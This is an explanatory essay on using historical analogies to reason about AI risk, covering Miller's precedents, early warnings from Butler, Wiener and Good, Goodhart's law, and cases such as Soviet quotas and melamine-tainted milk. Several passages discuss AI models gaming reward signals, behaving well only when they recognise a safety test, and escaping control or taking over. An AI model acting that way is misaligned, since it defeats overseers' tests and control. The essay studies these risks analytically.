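# What past technologies and institutions can teach about AI risk

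## What is the historical case for worrying about AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, planning or proving theorems. Some researchers fear that a superintelligence, a future system far more capable than people, could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. The usual objection is that this fear is speculation because no superintelligence has ever existed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* goes further, arguing that debates about AI "grow out of 1990s science fiction", above all that of the novelist Vernor Vinge, and that it is "a scandal" that his vision still shapes those debates.

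The historical case for worrying about AI is that superintelligence, though new, could go wrong in familiar ways. For example, suppliers have passed quality tests with poisoned goods, and hired armies have overthrown the rulers who paid them. The case relies on historical analogy, the inference that because a past case and a present one are alike in known respects, they will be alike in a further one. The economist James Miller made a broad version of this case in "Precedents for the Unprecedented", which appeared in January 2026 in the journal *SuperIntelligence* and on LessWrong, a web forum where people debate AI risk. He described thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong and matched each with past cases where a similar pattern did serious harm.

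### Training, agents and misalignment

These AI systems are models, which are very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these with a program rather than by hand. The program first feeds the model huge amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the model predicts the next word well. Later, the model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score called the reward signal, and the program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from a human rater, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests.

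Computer programs were already learning from a score in 1960, when Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. The paper described checkers programs that reviewed their past games and adjusted the weight they gave each feature of a position, based on which weights had gone with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, they could beat the people who had programmed them. Wiener concluded that such a program was already outside the "completely effective control" of its maker.

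A reward signal is a measurable proxy for the thing one cares about. A rater's approval stands in for a true answer, and a passed test stands in for code that works. When the proxy and the real goal conflict, training favours the proxy. Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want. Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which makes so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. "Pursues" here refers only to the result towards which a system's operation steadily tends, so the factory needs no wishes or feelings to fit the definition.

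An AI agent is a model that can take actions as well as answer questions. Software gives the model a goal and tools, such as a web browser or access to a company's files. The model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next action, often for many steps without a person's approval. Comparisons with soldiers, officials and employees apply mainly to agents, because an agent can do damage without anyone first having to follow its advice.

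Near-term AI risk is harm from systems that exist now or that companies are about to deploy, such as a wrong medical answer, a biased hiring tool, or an agent that deletes a firm's records. Long-term AI risk is harm, up to extinction or permanent loss of control, from systems much more capable than people. "Long-term" refers to the kind of harm and doesn't imply that it is far off. Miller wrote about long-term risk, although many of his precedents more closely resemble near-term harms.

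By late 2026, AI systems were far more advanced than when most of this literature began. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, now sell models that can write and correct software and work as agents on multi-step tasks with little supervision. These models still make mistakes that a competent professional would catch.

### Miller's thirteen precedents

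Miller argues that worries about superintelligence "track recurring failure modes in our world". He gives at least four cases under every heading, and more than a dozen under the first. The table shows one case per heading.

| Way AI could go wrong | Precedent | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Power asymmetry and takeover | Pizarro and the Inca Empire | A few hundred Spaniards seized the emperor and brought down a state of millions |
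| Power-seeking as a step towards almost any goal | The Bolsheviks in Russia | A party with a social programme put control of police, press and courts first |
| Hired power that turns inward | Rome's Praetorian Guard | The emperor's guards killed one emperor and auctioned the throne to the next |
| Misaligned optimisation and reward hacking | Melamine in Chinese milk | Suppliers added a nitrogen-rich chemical to pass a protein test, and infants died |
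| Speed and loss of human control | Knight Capital, 2012 | Trading software lost $440 million in 45 minutes while staff looked for the fault |
| Parasitism and the rewriting of values | *Ophiocordyceps* fungi | The fungus makes infected ants climb to places that suit its own reproduction |
| Races to the bottom | North Atlantic cod | Rival fleets went on fishing until the stock collapsed |
| Suffering and extractive systems | Congo Free State | Agents with rubber quotas to fill imposed forced labour and mutilation |
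| Externalities | Leaded petrol | Producers took the profits, and children bore the damage to their brains |
| Catastrophic collective decisions | July 1914 | Governments mobilised although they knew a continental war could follow |
| Selection for deception | Volkswagen's diesel engines | Software cut emissions only when it detected an official test |
| Institutional entrenchment | Border Gateway Protocol | The internet's 1989 routing system has no built-in security, and nobody can switch it off |
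| Value drift | The Franciscan order | Friars who had vowed poverty came to hold buildings and political influence |

Reward hacking, in the fourth row, means that an AI system scores well on its training or test signal without doing the intended task. Entrenchment means that others depend on a system so much that switching it off would cause more disruption than those in charge will accept. Miller found a small example in the AI industry. When OpenAI tried to retire its GPT-4o model, users who had grown attached to it or built their work around it campaigned until the company brought it back.

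Regulators measured car emissions under standard conditions. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised those conditions and ran the engine cleanly during the test, then let emissions rise on the road. Miller inferred that safety tests could favour AI models that behave well when they detect a test and differently afterwards. If the inference holds, the same mechanism operates in both cases: a test rewards whatever passes it, and recognising the test is one way to pass. But Volkswagen's engineers meant to cheat, and the developers of a model do not. The argument therefore depends on whether training can teach a model to recognise tests without anyone intending it, which we cannot learn from the history of the car industry.

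Other entries are weaker analogies. The ant fungus evolved by natural selection over a very long time. It supports the idea that one organism can redirect another's behaviour, but it doesn't support any particular claim about software and people.

Miller wrote the essay with extensive AI assistance and said that he could not have produced it otherwise. He regarded this as evidence of how far the technology had come. Because a writer with such a tool can find precedents for almost any thesis in an afternoon, the number of cases adds little to the argument, which depends on how well each mechanism applies to AI.

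### Early warnings about machines

Miller's catalogue combines three older lines of thought. The oldest appears in *Darwin Among the Machines*, Samuel Butler's mock-solemn letter to a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863, which applied the new theory of evolution to machinery. Butler wrote that human preference does for machines what natural selection does for animals, and that machines were improving much faster: "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He expected them to keep people roughly as people keep dogs and horses, on the whole kindly. He then proposed that humanity destroy every machine at once, and added that if readers thought this impossible, their servitude had already begun. The machines in his letter win without ever fighting back, because people cannot do without them. Miller's entry on entrenchment has the same logic.

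In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, supposed that thinking machines would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to one another. He concluded that we should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

Wiener argued that engineers may be able to understand any machine they build and still understand it too late, because it finishes its task before they have worked out what it is doing. He compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because no signal tells him where his limbs are. An off switch is of little use to someone who doesn't know when to press it. Wiener therefore wanted people to be "quite sure" that the purpose they put into a fast machine is the one they really desire. He also warned that a machine that learned strategy from war games would learn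 to win by the rules of the game. If those rules misstated what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. He still supported building one early, and opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on it.

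The charge about science fiction is still partly right. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of the harms AI could do to whole societies, traces the same line from Butler to Good and acknowledges that fiction writers recognised the danger first. The age of the worry doesn't make it correct, but by the 1960s it had definite premises that a critic can attack one at a time. Good's premise matters especially because precedents cannot replace it. Pizarro's conquest illustrates what a large advantage in power can do, but it gives no evidence about whether machines will ever hold one over people.

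### Accidents in which every part works

Safety science, the study of how accidents arise in complex technology and how to prevent them, grew out of disasters in industry, aviation and spaceflight. One of its main findings is that accidents can happen even when no part is broken. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a standard accuracy score for AI classifiers, explains that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it depends on how components interact. Engineers can therefore check every component against its specification, approve them all, and still have an unsafe system. The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "normal accidents" for those we should expect in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to the next too fast for anyone to intervene.

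Critch and Russell point to the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted in a way that wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. No single company was responsible. People reversed the damage afterwards, but Critch and Russell warn that this may not always be possible as AI grows more powerful and widespread. The example also shows that harm on the scale of a society can come from many systems that each do what their owners asked, whereas the debate about long-term risk tends to picture one misaligned system.

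The safety of a technology depends partly on the people who build and run it. The engineer Nancy Leveson defined system safety as the management of hazards "through analysis, design and management procedures". *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) applies her approach to AI in reply to the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned from a panel of scientists. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies with the organisations behind the *Challenger* shuttle, the Three Mile Island reactor and the Boeing 737 MAX. It concludes that an organisation can complete its safety procedures in full and still cause a catastrophe. This argument applies at any level of AI capability, so it isn't open to the objection that superintelligence has never existed. The evidence is limited, though, because all three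 cases ended in disaster and so cannot show how many organisations with the same habits avoided it.

### Bureaucracies and markets as artificial agents

Another tradition treats organisations as artificial agents that people have lived among for centuries. Wiener, an early proponent, wrote in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that any organisation using people as cogs is a machine, whatever its parts are made of. He counted bureaus, armies and corporations among these "machines of flesh and blood". He argued that handing a decision to these organisations carries the same danger as handing it to a computer, because people who ask the wrong question won't get the right answer from either.

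In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022), Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, argued that the three process information in similar ways. Each handles more information than a human mind can by reducing the world to narrow inputs (prices in a market, entries on a form, bits in a computer) and finding patterns in them without grasping the context. Danzig argued that this gives them common faults, including opacity, brittleness, lack of common sense and a tendency to slip out of control.

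This comparison led Danzig to propose that a machine that keeps learning should be managed like a junior official. Engineers usually test a machine, accept it and put it to work. Under Danzig's proposal, its employer would train and certify it, keep it under probation, supervision and audit, and then expand its duties or dismiss it. He acknowledged that societies took centuries to develop their controls on bureaucracies and markets, and that they will have much less time to do so for machine intelligence.

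The most popular version of this idea is *The Handover* (2023), in which the Cambridge political scientist David Runciman describes states and corporations as robots that people began building a few hundred years ago, with powers beyond any individual's and no need ever to die. Blake Smith, reviewing the book for the *Literary Review*, drew the implication that these older artificial intelligences are also the best means of restraining the new one, which complicates the case for alarm. Runciman called states and corporations "both like and unlike AIs", in a line quoted by Kirkus Reviews.

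The historical record gives reasons for both reassurance and worry. Danzig observed that bureaucracies and markets struck people as artificial and alienating when they were new, and that the feeling faded. He expected the most pressing problems to come from how existing bureaucracies and markets use machine intelligence, rather than from what the machines do by themselves. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* likewise groups today's models with markets and state bureaucracies, as systems for reorganising information that people have produced. These comparisons could suggest that AI is a manageable addition to a familiar set of institutions. Critch and Russell drew a darker lesson from the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to shut down or even regulate.

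### Three separate claims

The historical case combines three claims that need different kinds of evidence, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

One claim in the historical case for worrying about AI is that the causes of failures in the milk trade or at NASA also operate in AI systems and the companies that build them. Testing this requires both observations of AI and rules for telling a common cause from a surface likeness. If models never exploited their reward signals, the melamine scandal would be no reason to expect that they will.

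The historical case also assumes that its lessons transfer to AI, but a remedy can fail in a new setting even when the problem has the same cause. Auditors restrain officials because an auditor can read a file about as fast as an official can write it. That condition doesn't hold for machines that, as Wiener warned, act faster than people can check them.

The claim that the past indicates the odds requires the most evidence. It needs a reference class, meaning a set of comparable past cases, and a base rate, meaning how often the outcome occurred in that set. Miller's list cannot provide either, because he looked for cases that ended badly. An estimate of the odds would also have to count the technologies that frightened people but did little harm, and the hired armies that stayed loyal.

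## When can a past event tell us anything about AI?

Every row of Miller's table could be the basis for an argument from analogy. Such an argument uses a case that people understand fairly well, which philosophers call the source, to draw a conclusion about a less familiar case, the target. The conclusion can be false even when the similarities are real. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that good and bad analogies share the same form and that nobody has found a general rule that separates them.

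### What makes an analogy good

Counting likenesses is an unreliable way to judge whether a past event can tell us anything about AI. John Stuart Mill proposed that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, there is a 90% chance that they will agree in the next one. But properties don't come in countable units, and the person making the argument chooses which ones to list, so an advocate will list more likenesses and fewer differences than a critic.

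An additional similarity can weaken an argument from analogy. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today, but it was more likely to have life then because cold hinders life.

In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse improved on counting similarities by setting out an analogy in two columns, one for each case. The rows show how the cases are alike or different, and each column shows how the features of one case are connected, such as whether one causes another. Hesse required the shared features to be causally connected, in the known case, to the feature being inferred in the new case. She also required that there be no strong reason to deny that the same kind of cause operates in the new case, and no known essential difference between the two. For example,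 physicists once modelled heat as a fluid, but on Hesse's account that analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

These requirements are a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning as they attracted the fluid. He knew of no cause that linked the twelve properties to this attraction, but he had a strong correlation and proposed an experiment to test it.

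Paul Bartha, another philosopher, proposed a more flexible version with two conditions in 2010. First, the source must have a clear connection between the known similarities and the further feature. This connection may be a cause, a correlation or a mathematical proof. Second, there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, and no known critical difference that would prevent it. Whether a difference is critical depends on the conclusion, so the same comparison can support one claim about AI but not another.

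### A worked example

Suppose a hospital buys an infusion pump, a machine that drips a drug into a patient at a set rate. The pump's software has a fault that appears only when a nurse corrects a dose within a second of typing it. The testers typed too slowly to trigger it, so the pump passed. A nurse on a busy ward quickly corrects a dose, the pump keeps the old figure, and the patient receives ten times the right amount. The hospital later considers using an AI agent to order medicines, and wants to know whether the accident is relevant.

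The pump failed because something that came up in ordinary work, but not in the tests, triggered a fault. Nobody checked the dose before it reached the patient. The table compares the two cases, and its last column marks the features that mattered to the accident.

| Feature | Infusion pump | AI agent | Did the accident depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Testers tried a small share of the possible inputs | The same | Yes |
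| Conditions of use | Nurses typed faster than the testers | Staff write requests that no tester thought of | Yes |
| Later checks | Nobody checked the dose | A pharmacist may approve each order | Yes |
| Origin of the fault | A programmer wrote a bad line of code | Training produced it | No |
| Task | Delivering a drug | Ordering drugs | No |

The agent is harder to test than the pump was, because it accepts anything staff can write, while the pump accepts only a few numbers. The hospital therefore has good reason to think that the agent, like the pump, could pass its tests and still have a fault that appears only in use. If a pharmacist checks every order, the fault may remain but is less likely to affect a patient.

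That conclusion holds whatever the origin of the fault, but the remedy depends heavily on it. An engineer can find and correct the pump's bad line of code. Nobody wrote the agent's fault, and there may be no single line to correct, so the pump's repair is a poor guide to repairing the agent. The accident also doesn't show how often agents fail after passing their tests. And because the pump could not recognise a test, the accident is no evidence that an agent would behave well only while being tested.

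### Four uses of a precedent

People cite precedents for AI risk in at least four ways, and each needs different evidence. The case of Knight Capital, whose staff failed to stop its trading software in time, can illustrate all four.

One well-documented case is enough to prove that something can happen. Knight Capital's staff didn't switch off a harmful program in time, which disproves the claim that people always will. To apply the case to AI, we need only add that AI systems have no feature that rules out the same failure.

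A precedent can also suggest a mechanism. Perhaps Knight lost so much because its software acted faster than people could diagnose the fault. If so, a fast AI agent with authority to spend money could fail in the same way, but confirming this hypothesis takes observations of AI systems. The discovery that meperidine relieves pain shows how an analogy can guide testing. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that the new compound made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He conjectured that it might share morphine's narcotic effects, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it was an effective painkiller.

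A base rate requires a count of the cases that ended well as well as those that ended badly. To estimate how often new trading software ruins a firm, a researcher would start with every firm that installed some, and Knight would be one of many. The cases also have to suit the question. The economists Carmen Reinhart and Ken Rogoff assembled 350 financial crises from eight centuries, and in late 2008 and early 2009 they used them to argue that the current recession would last much longer than an ordinary one. According to the Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto*, they were right. Their collection could help show what follows a crisis, but not how often crises happen, because it contained only crises.

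A small number of past cases gives only a rough base rate. A Belfer Center manifesto describes a study that found 16 cases in the last 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. Even if those 16 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The manifesto also describes a comparison of the United States and China with the Europe of 1914, which concluded that war in the coming decade was "still unlikely". Knowledge of a particular case can move the estimate far from the base rate.

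A policy lesson needs the most support. There must be evidence that the remedy caused the good result, that it would work on the same cause in the new setting, and that its drawbacks would be acceptable there. An automatic cut-off would have saved Knight a great deal of money, and stopping one firm's trading for an afternoon does little harm. But stopping an AI agent that runs a hospital's drug supply could hurt patients, so the lesson would have to include a way to keep supplying drugs without the agent.

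Many disputes over AI analogies begin when someone uses an example that shows something can happen as evidence of how often it happens. Volkswagen's diesel engines show that a product can behave well only while being tested. We can't infer from them what share of products do this, let alone what share of AI models will. If a critic replies that most products behave the same outside tests, that addresses how common the problem is but doesn't show that it can't happen.

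### How far a precedent should change a belief

Probability theory gives a way to measure this. The odds of a hypothesis after seeing some evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

When the evidence would have turned up whether or not the claim was true, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. This is often the case with historical examples, because history is large and writers search it for examples that support their point.

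Suppose rulers have hired armed forces 10,000 times in history, and the force turned on the ruler in 0.1% of cases. (All the numbers here are invented.) That makes ten coups, enough to fill an essay with vivid examples. If the rate were 10%, there would be 1,000 coups, but the essayist would pick the ten most vivid, and readers would see much the same essay.

Two cases from a random draw can be much stronger evidence than ten cases that somebody went looking for. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the higher rate is correct and an 80% chance that the lower one is. A determined essayist is certain to find ten examples if coups are common and, say, 95% likely to find them if coups are rare. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05, so the ten examples should raise the reader's 20% to only 21%. If a historian instead draws 20 of the 10,000 episodes at random and finds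 two coups, that result is about 1,500 times more likely under the higher rate, and it should raise the reader's 20% to above 99%.

Even a selectively chosen example can prove that something is possible. A single coup by a hired army refutes the claim that hired armies never rebel, however the essayist found it. But even from a reliable rate of rebellion among hired armies, we could infer little about AI agents unless the causes of rebellion also operate in them.

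The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses the problem that facts people already know add no new evidence. A reader who has known about the Praetorian Guard since school has already taken it into account. The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested a more modest role for analogies, showing that a new hypothesis deserves a high enough starting probability to be worth testing. Others let people revise their starting probabilities by reflecting on old facts, but have no rule for how large the revision should be. Bas van Fraassen objected that following a fixed rule for raising confidence without new evidence can lead someone to accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money.

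Observations of AI avoid this problem because they are new. If a precedent leads researchers to predict a particular failure in a model, and they then find it where it would otherwise have been unlikely, the finding raises the probability as ordinary evidence does.

### How governments have used analogies

The best-known study of analogies in government, Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992), covers the American decisions of 1965 to fight in Vietnam. Khong used interviews with senior officials and newly declassified documents to examine the three comparisons that mattered most. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and war came anyway. In Korea in 1950, American troops intervened and the South survived. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese forces defeated a French garrison and ended French rule. Munich and Korea were arguments for intervening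 in Vietnam, while Dien Bien Phu was an argument against it.

Khong argued that officials used the comparisons to process information and make decisions, rather than only citing them as precedents for policies they had already chosen, and that the three analogies together can account for their choices. Khong also drew on psychology to explain why policymakers often use analogies badly.

The Korean War shows how a correct reading of one case can mislead people about another. American Diplomacy's *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) argues that the major Communist powers directed the Korean War so heavily that they eclipsed the aims of local Communists, whereas the Vietnam War had roots in the country itself. On this account, officials understood Korea well enough but mistakenly applied its lesson to a war with a different cause. Both wars took place in a divided Asian country with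 a Communist north and an American ally in the south, but in Bartha's terms officials missed a critical difference.

Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and the historian Ernest May taught officials to avoid such mistakes. According to getAbstract's summary, their book *Thinking in Time* (1986) advised officials to begin any decision by separating what they know, what is unclear and what they merely presume. If an AI model has passed a safety test, for example, officials know the result. It may be unclear whether the model recognised the test, and they are presuming that it will behave the same way in use.

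May's second exercise for testing an analogy, as the Belfer Center recounts, was to write it at the top of a page, draw a line down the middle, and list similarities on one side and differences on the other. He advised anyone who couldn't find at least three of each to consult a historian. Neustadt and May's own cases included the American swine flu scare of 1976, when the memory of the 1918 pandemic spurred officials to act against a pandemic that never came. According to Shortform's *Thinking in Time Summary*, that memory also led them to neglect crucial differences between the two situations.

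May's page makes people look for differences but doesn't show which ones matter, so a person could list three trivial differences and still rely on the comparison. Adding Bartha's test would help, because people would then check whether the outcome in the old case depended on each feature that is missing from the new one.

### The dispute over AI analogies

There are many comparisons to test. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023) surveys 55 of them and sorts them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, how they use it, or what side effects it has. They include comparisons to brains, aliens, markets, electricity, nuclear weapons and "autocomplete on steroids".

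Maas was mainly concerned that each comparison directs lawmakers towards particular problems and remedies. If AI is a product, product safety law seems to cover it, although such law doesn't address dangers that arise during development. Under American law, a chatbot's maker might escape liability for what the chatbot writes if it is like a search engine, but might not if it is more like an author. Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war, and these comparisons have very different consequences for whether the weapons are legal.

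We are less sure how much these choices sway people. The survey cites a 2011 experiment in which some participants read about crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". Most people in both groups preferred policing and punishment, but the majority was smaller among those who read about a virus, who put more weight on measures like those in public health.

One of Maas's examples shows how a policy lesson can fail to carry over to AI when the reason it worked is missing. Security researchers often publish the software flaws they find, and this has traditionally helped defenders because they can repair the flaws. Some people have argued from this that AI researchers should publish freely too. But some uses of AI exploit weaknesses in society, such as people's readiness to believe a convincing fake, and those are much harder to fix.

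Other writers value analogies mainly as an aid to imagination. Iskander Rehman, in Engelsberg Ideas' *Making sense of the AI revolution*, argued that analogies should open up possibilities rather than "dictate clear probabilities", and recommended combining several. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in Washington in June 2024 that took a similar approach. The organisers gave 12 participants two hopeful scenarios for 2045 and three case studies of earlier technologies and monopolies, then asked how society might get from the present to those futures. They thought that history had made the discussion more imaginative and more realistic, but they hadn't designed the workshop to measure this and recommended that future workshops do so.

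People arguing about AI risk often use an analogy as a reason for their conclusion, not just as an illustration. *Analogy bank for AI safety*, a post on a forum for the effective altruism movement, gives an example: cigarettes may do more harm than good and governments regulate them, so governments should regulate AI, which may also do more harm than good. This argument works only if AI and cigarettes are alike in the ways that justify regulation. The post refers readers to Matthew Barnett for more on how an audience can mistake an illustration for a reason.

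Barnett argued that most AI risk analogies give the impression of a detailed, credible model of how AI will behave when no such model exists. He also argued that people choose them selectively. One popular analogy compares training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but maul its owner as an adult. Barnett asked why the animal should be a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. He accepted analogies as a way to explain an idea, and as members of a reference class if someone has searched for all the relevant cases. He wanted claims about what AI will do to rest on direct arguments about AI.

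Several people replied that this was impossible for systems that don't exist yet. They pointed out that Barnett's own forecast, in which AIs are born into human society and grow up as part of it, sounds like a comparison with children. They added that an explicit analogy at least lets readers see the assumption and challenge it. Barnett answered that his forecast described his expectations and was not meant as an argument. Another reply was that an analogy shouldn't be judged by overall similarity. Comparing a language model to a mattress can help make one narrow point, even though the two differ in most other ways.

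Barnett is right that comparing AI to a chimpanzee or a retriever can't show whether it is more likely to turn out dangerous or friendly, but his critics are right that a comparison can still show that something is possible or suggest what to look for. The comparison is more useful if we ask why the two animals turn out differently. People bred dogs for tameness over thousands of years, while a chimpanzee raised in a house still has the inherited temperament of a wild animal. AI training shapes the model itself, so in some ways it is closer to breeding than to upbringing. But it can also produce reward hacking, which researchers can test for directly.

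## Do AI systems game their targets as people and institutions do?

Gaming a target is the easiest historical comparison to check, because researchers can give a model a target and count how often it cheats. It is also the comparison in which AI systems most closely match the historical cases, which follow Goodhart's law.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote about governments that tried to steer the economy using statistical relationships found in past data. He observed that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised a simpler version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

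Suppose a company runs a website that answers customers' questions. It notices that its longer answers are more useful, so it starts paying writers by the word. Suppose also that each question has four facts worth knowing, and an answer gives one every 50 words. After 200 words, the rest is padding, and every 200 words of padding wastes enough of the reader's time to cancel out the value of one fact.

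| Words in the answer | Useful facts | Cost of padding | Value to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 200 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 400 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 800 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 1,200 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

If the company has only ever seen answers of up to 200 words, length looks like a perfect measure of value, and paying for slightly longer answers helps. Paying for much longer ones produces answers that are worse than no answer. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this a strong Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far harms the real goal. Under a weak Goodhart's law, pushing further is useless but harmless. That would happen here if readers could skip the padding without any effort, because the value would then stay at 4. They proved that the outcome depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very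 large amount. If huge errors are fairly common, a search for the highest score can find answers whose scores are far too high instead of good answers.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguished four ways in which a measure and a goal come apart.

The regressional variant comes from ordinary error. Suppose raters give answers an average score of 50, and random error in the scores varies as much as true quality does. If both follow a bell curve, an answer that scores 80 has an expected quality of only 65, because on average half of its lead is luck. Expected quality still rises with the score, but by less than the score does. This happens with any imperfect measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act on, gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. It treats this variant as the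 easiest to correct, since anyone who knows the size of the error can allow for it.

The website's 1,200-word answers are an extremal failure. Strong pressure to score well on the measure pushed the answers outside the range where anyone had checked the measure. This kind of failure is harder to anticipate because there is no sign of it in the ordinary range.

In the causal variant, acting on the measure breaks its connection to the goal. Perhaps the long answers were useful because knowledgeable writers had more to say, and telling an ignorant writer to write more won't add that knowledge.

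The adversarial variant needs a second party with its own aims, such as a writer who pastes in irrelevant text to earn more. Most of the famous historical examples are adversarial. The other three variants need no opponent, so they can arise in AI training even if the model has nothing like an intention to cheat.

### Soviet quotas

Soviet planners gave factories quotas in tons, square metres or roubles. According to *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010), a factory director whose monthly output fell one percentage point short of plan lost a bonus usually worth 20 to 50% of basic salary. Promotion also depended on fulfilling the plan.

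Some factories met their quotas with real goods that fit the quota better than they fit customers' needs. When the plan was in tons, steelworks made sheet too heavy, because they risked missing the target if they filled orders for thin sheet. Lorries made pointless journeys to fulfil plans in ton-kilometres. Khrushchev complained about heavy chandeliers, which factories made to meet quotas in tons, and oversized sofas, which were the easiest way to meet quotas in roubles. Economic historians repeat these examples but regard many as partly anecdotal. Planners added targets for costs and product mix, but each caused its own distortion. A target for cutting costs, for example, discouraged factories from making better goods.

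Other managers reported goods that didn't exist. Russians called these fictional additions *pripiski*, and the evidence for them is much better because investigators and courts kept files. In July 1946 a secret government decree ordered a crackdown. Courts held 160 trials between that October and the following June. Prosecutors charged 249 people in the first four months, and courts convicted 242 of them. Four defendants received death sentences. These files cover only people who were caught, so they don't show how common the fraud was. Former officials who emigrated told Western researchers that small falsifications were everywhere but large ones were rare. A customer who had been promised steel would notice if none arrived, so a supplier who invented a large delivery needed the customer's help to hide it.

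The worst known case began in 1958, when Khrushchev launched a campaign to match American meat consumption by 1965. Aleksei Larionov, the party chief of Riazan province, promised spectacular results. According to Harrison, officials slaughtered huge numbers of livestock, including horses, counted the same meat repeatedly as it moved between provinces, and recorded future deliveries as already made. The scheme collapsed in a public scandal in January 1961, and Larionov shot himself. Slaughtering the herds is a clear case of the strong form of Goodhart's law, because it raised that year's figure by using up the animals that would have supplied later years.

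A target can be badly gamed and still achieve much of what the people who set it wanted, as happened with Soviet production quotas. Harrison (2002), in *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, calls Soviet production statistics "a strong illustration of Goodhart's law", but also compares the official growth rate for 1950 to 1987, 5.2% a year, with an American intelligence estimate of 3.8%. Some of the gap comes from differences in accounting rather than cheating. Even at the lower rate, the economy grew almost fourfold.

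The best-known Soviet example is the least reliable. In the usual version, a nail factory with a quota by number made thousands of tiny nails, and when planners changed the quota to weight, it made a few gigantic ones. A 1950s cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil* showed the giant nail hanging from cranes while an official boasted of fulfilling the plan. In 1957 *Newsweek* reported, more mildly, that a factory in Kuibyshev had made only small nails and then only large ones. That may have happened, but the cartoon seems to be older than the article, so we can't tell whether the joke was based on a real factory or the report was based on the joke. The steel sheet example shows the same problem and is better supported.

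### Melamine and rats

The Chinese milk scandal of 2008 shows how a test can fail to measure what it is supposed to. Buyers paid for milk partly by its protein content, so suppliers who watered it down needed to hide the missing protein. The standard test measured nitrogen and multiplied the result by about 6.4 to estimate protein, which is reasonable for real milk because nearly all its nitrogen is in protein. Suppliers added melamine, an industrial chemical used in plastics, which is two-thirds nitrogen by weight, so one gram registered as about four grams of protein.

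Melamine formed stones in babies' kidneys. The World Health Organization reported that nearly 300,000 children fell ill, more than 50,000 went to hospital and six died. The nitrogen test had worked well as long as nobody had a reason to add nitrogen from another source. Once payment depended on the test, people had a reason to add melamine, which raised the reading more than milk did. Regulators later set limits on melamine, which laboratories can detect directly, but those limits don't cover other nitrogen-rich chemicals.

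The best-documented example of a bounty that backfired comes from colonial Hanoi. In 1902, French officials feared that rats in the city's new sewers would spread plague, so they offered a small payment for each rat killed. They asked people to bring only the tails, to avoid having thousands of dead rats at city hall. The historian Michael Vann says in *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018) that he came across the episode in a French archive, in a file of more than a hundred sheets listing each day's kills. The daily totals rose from a few hundred to over 20,000.

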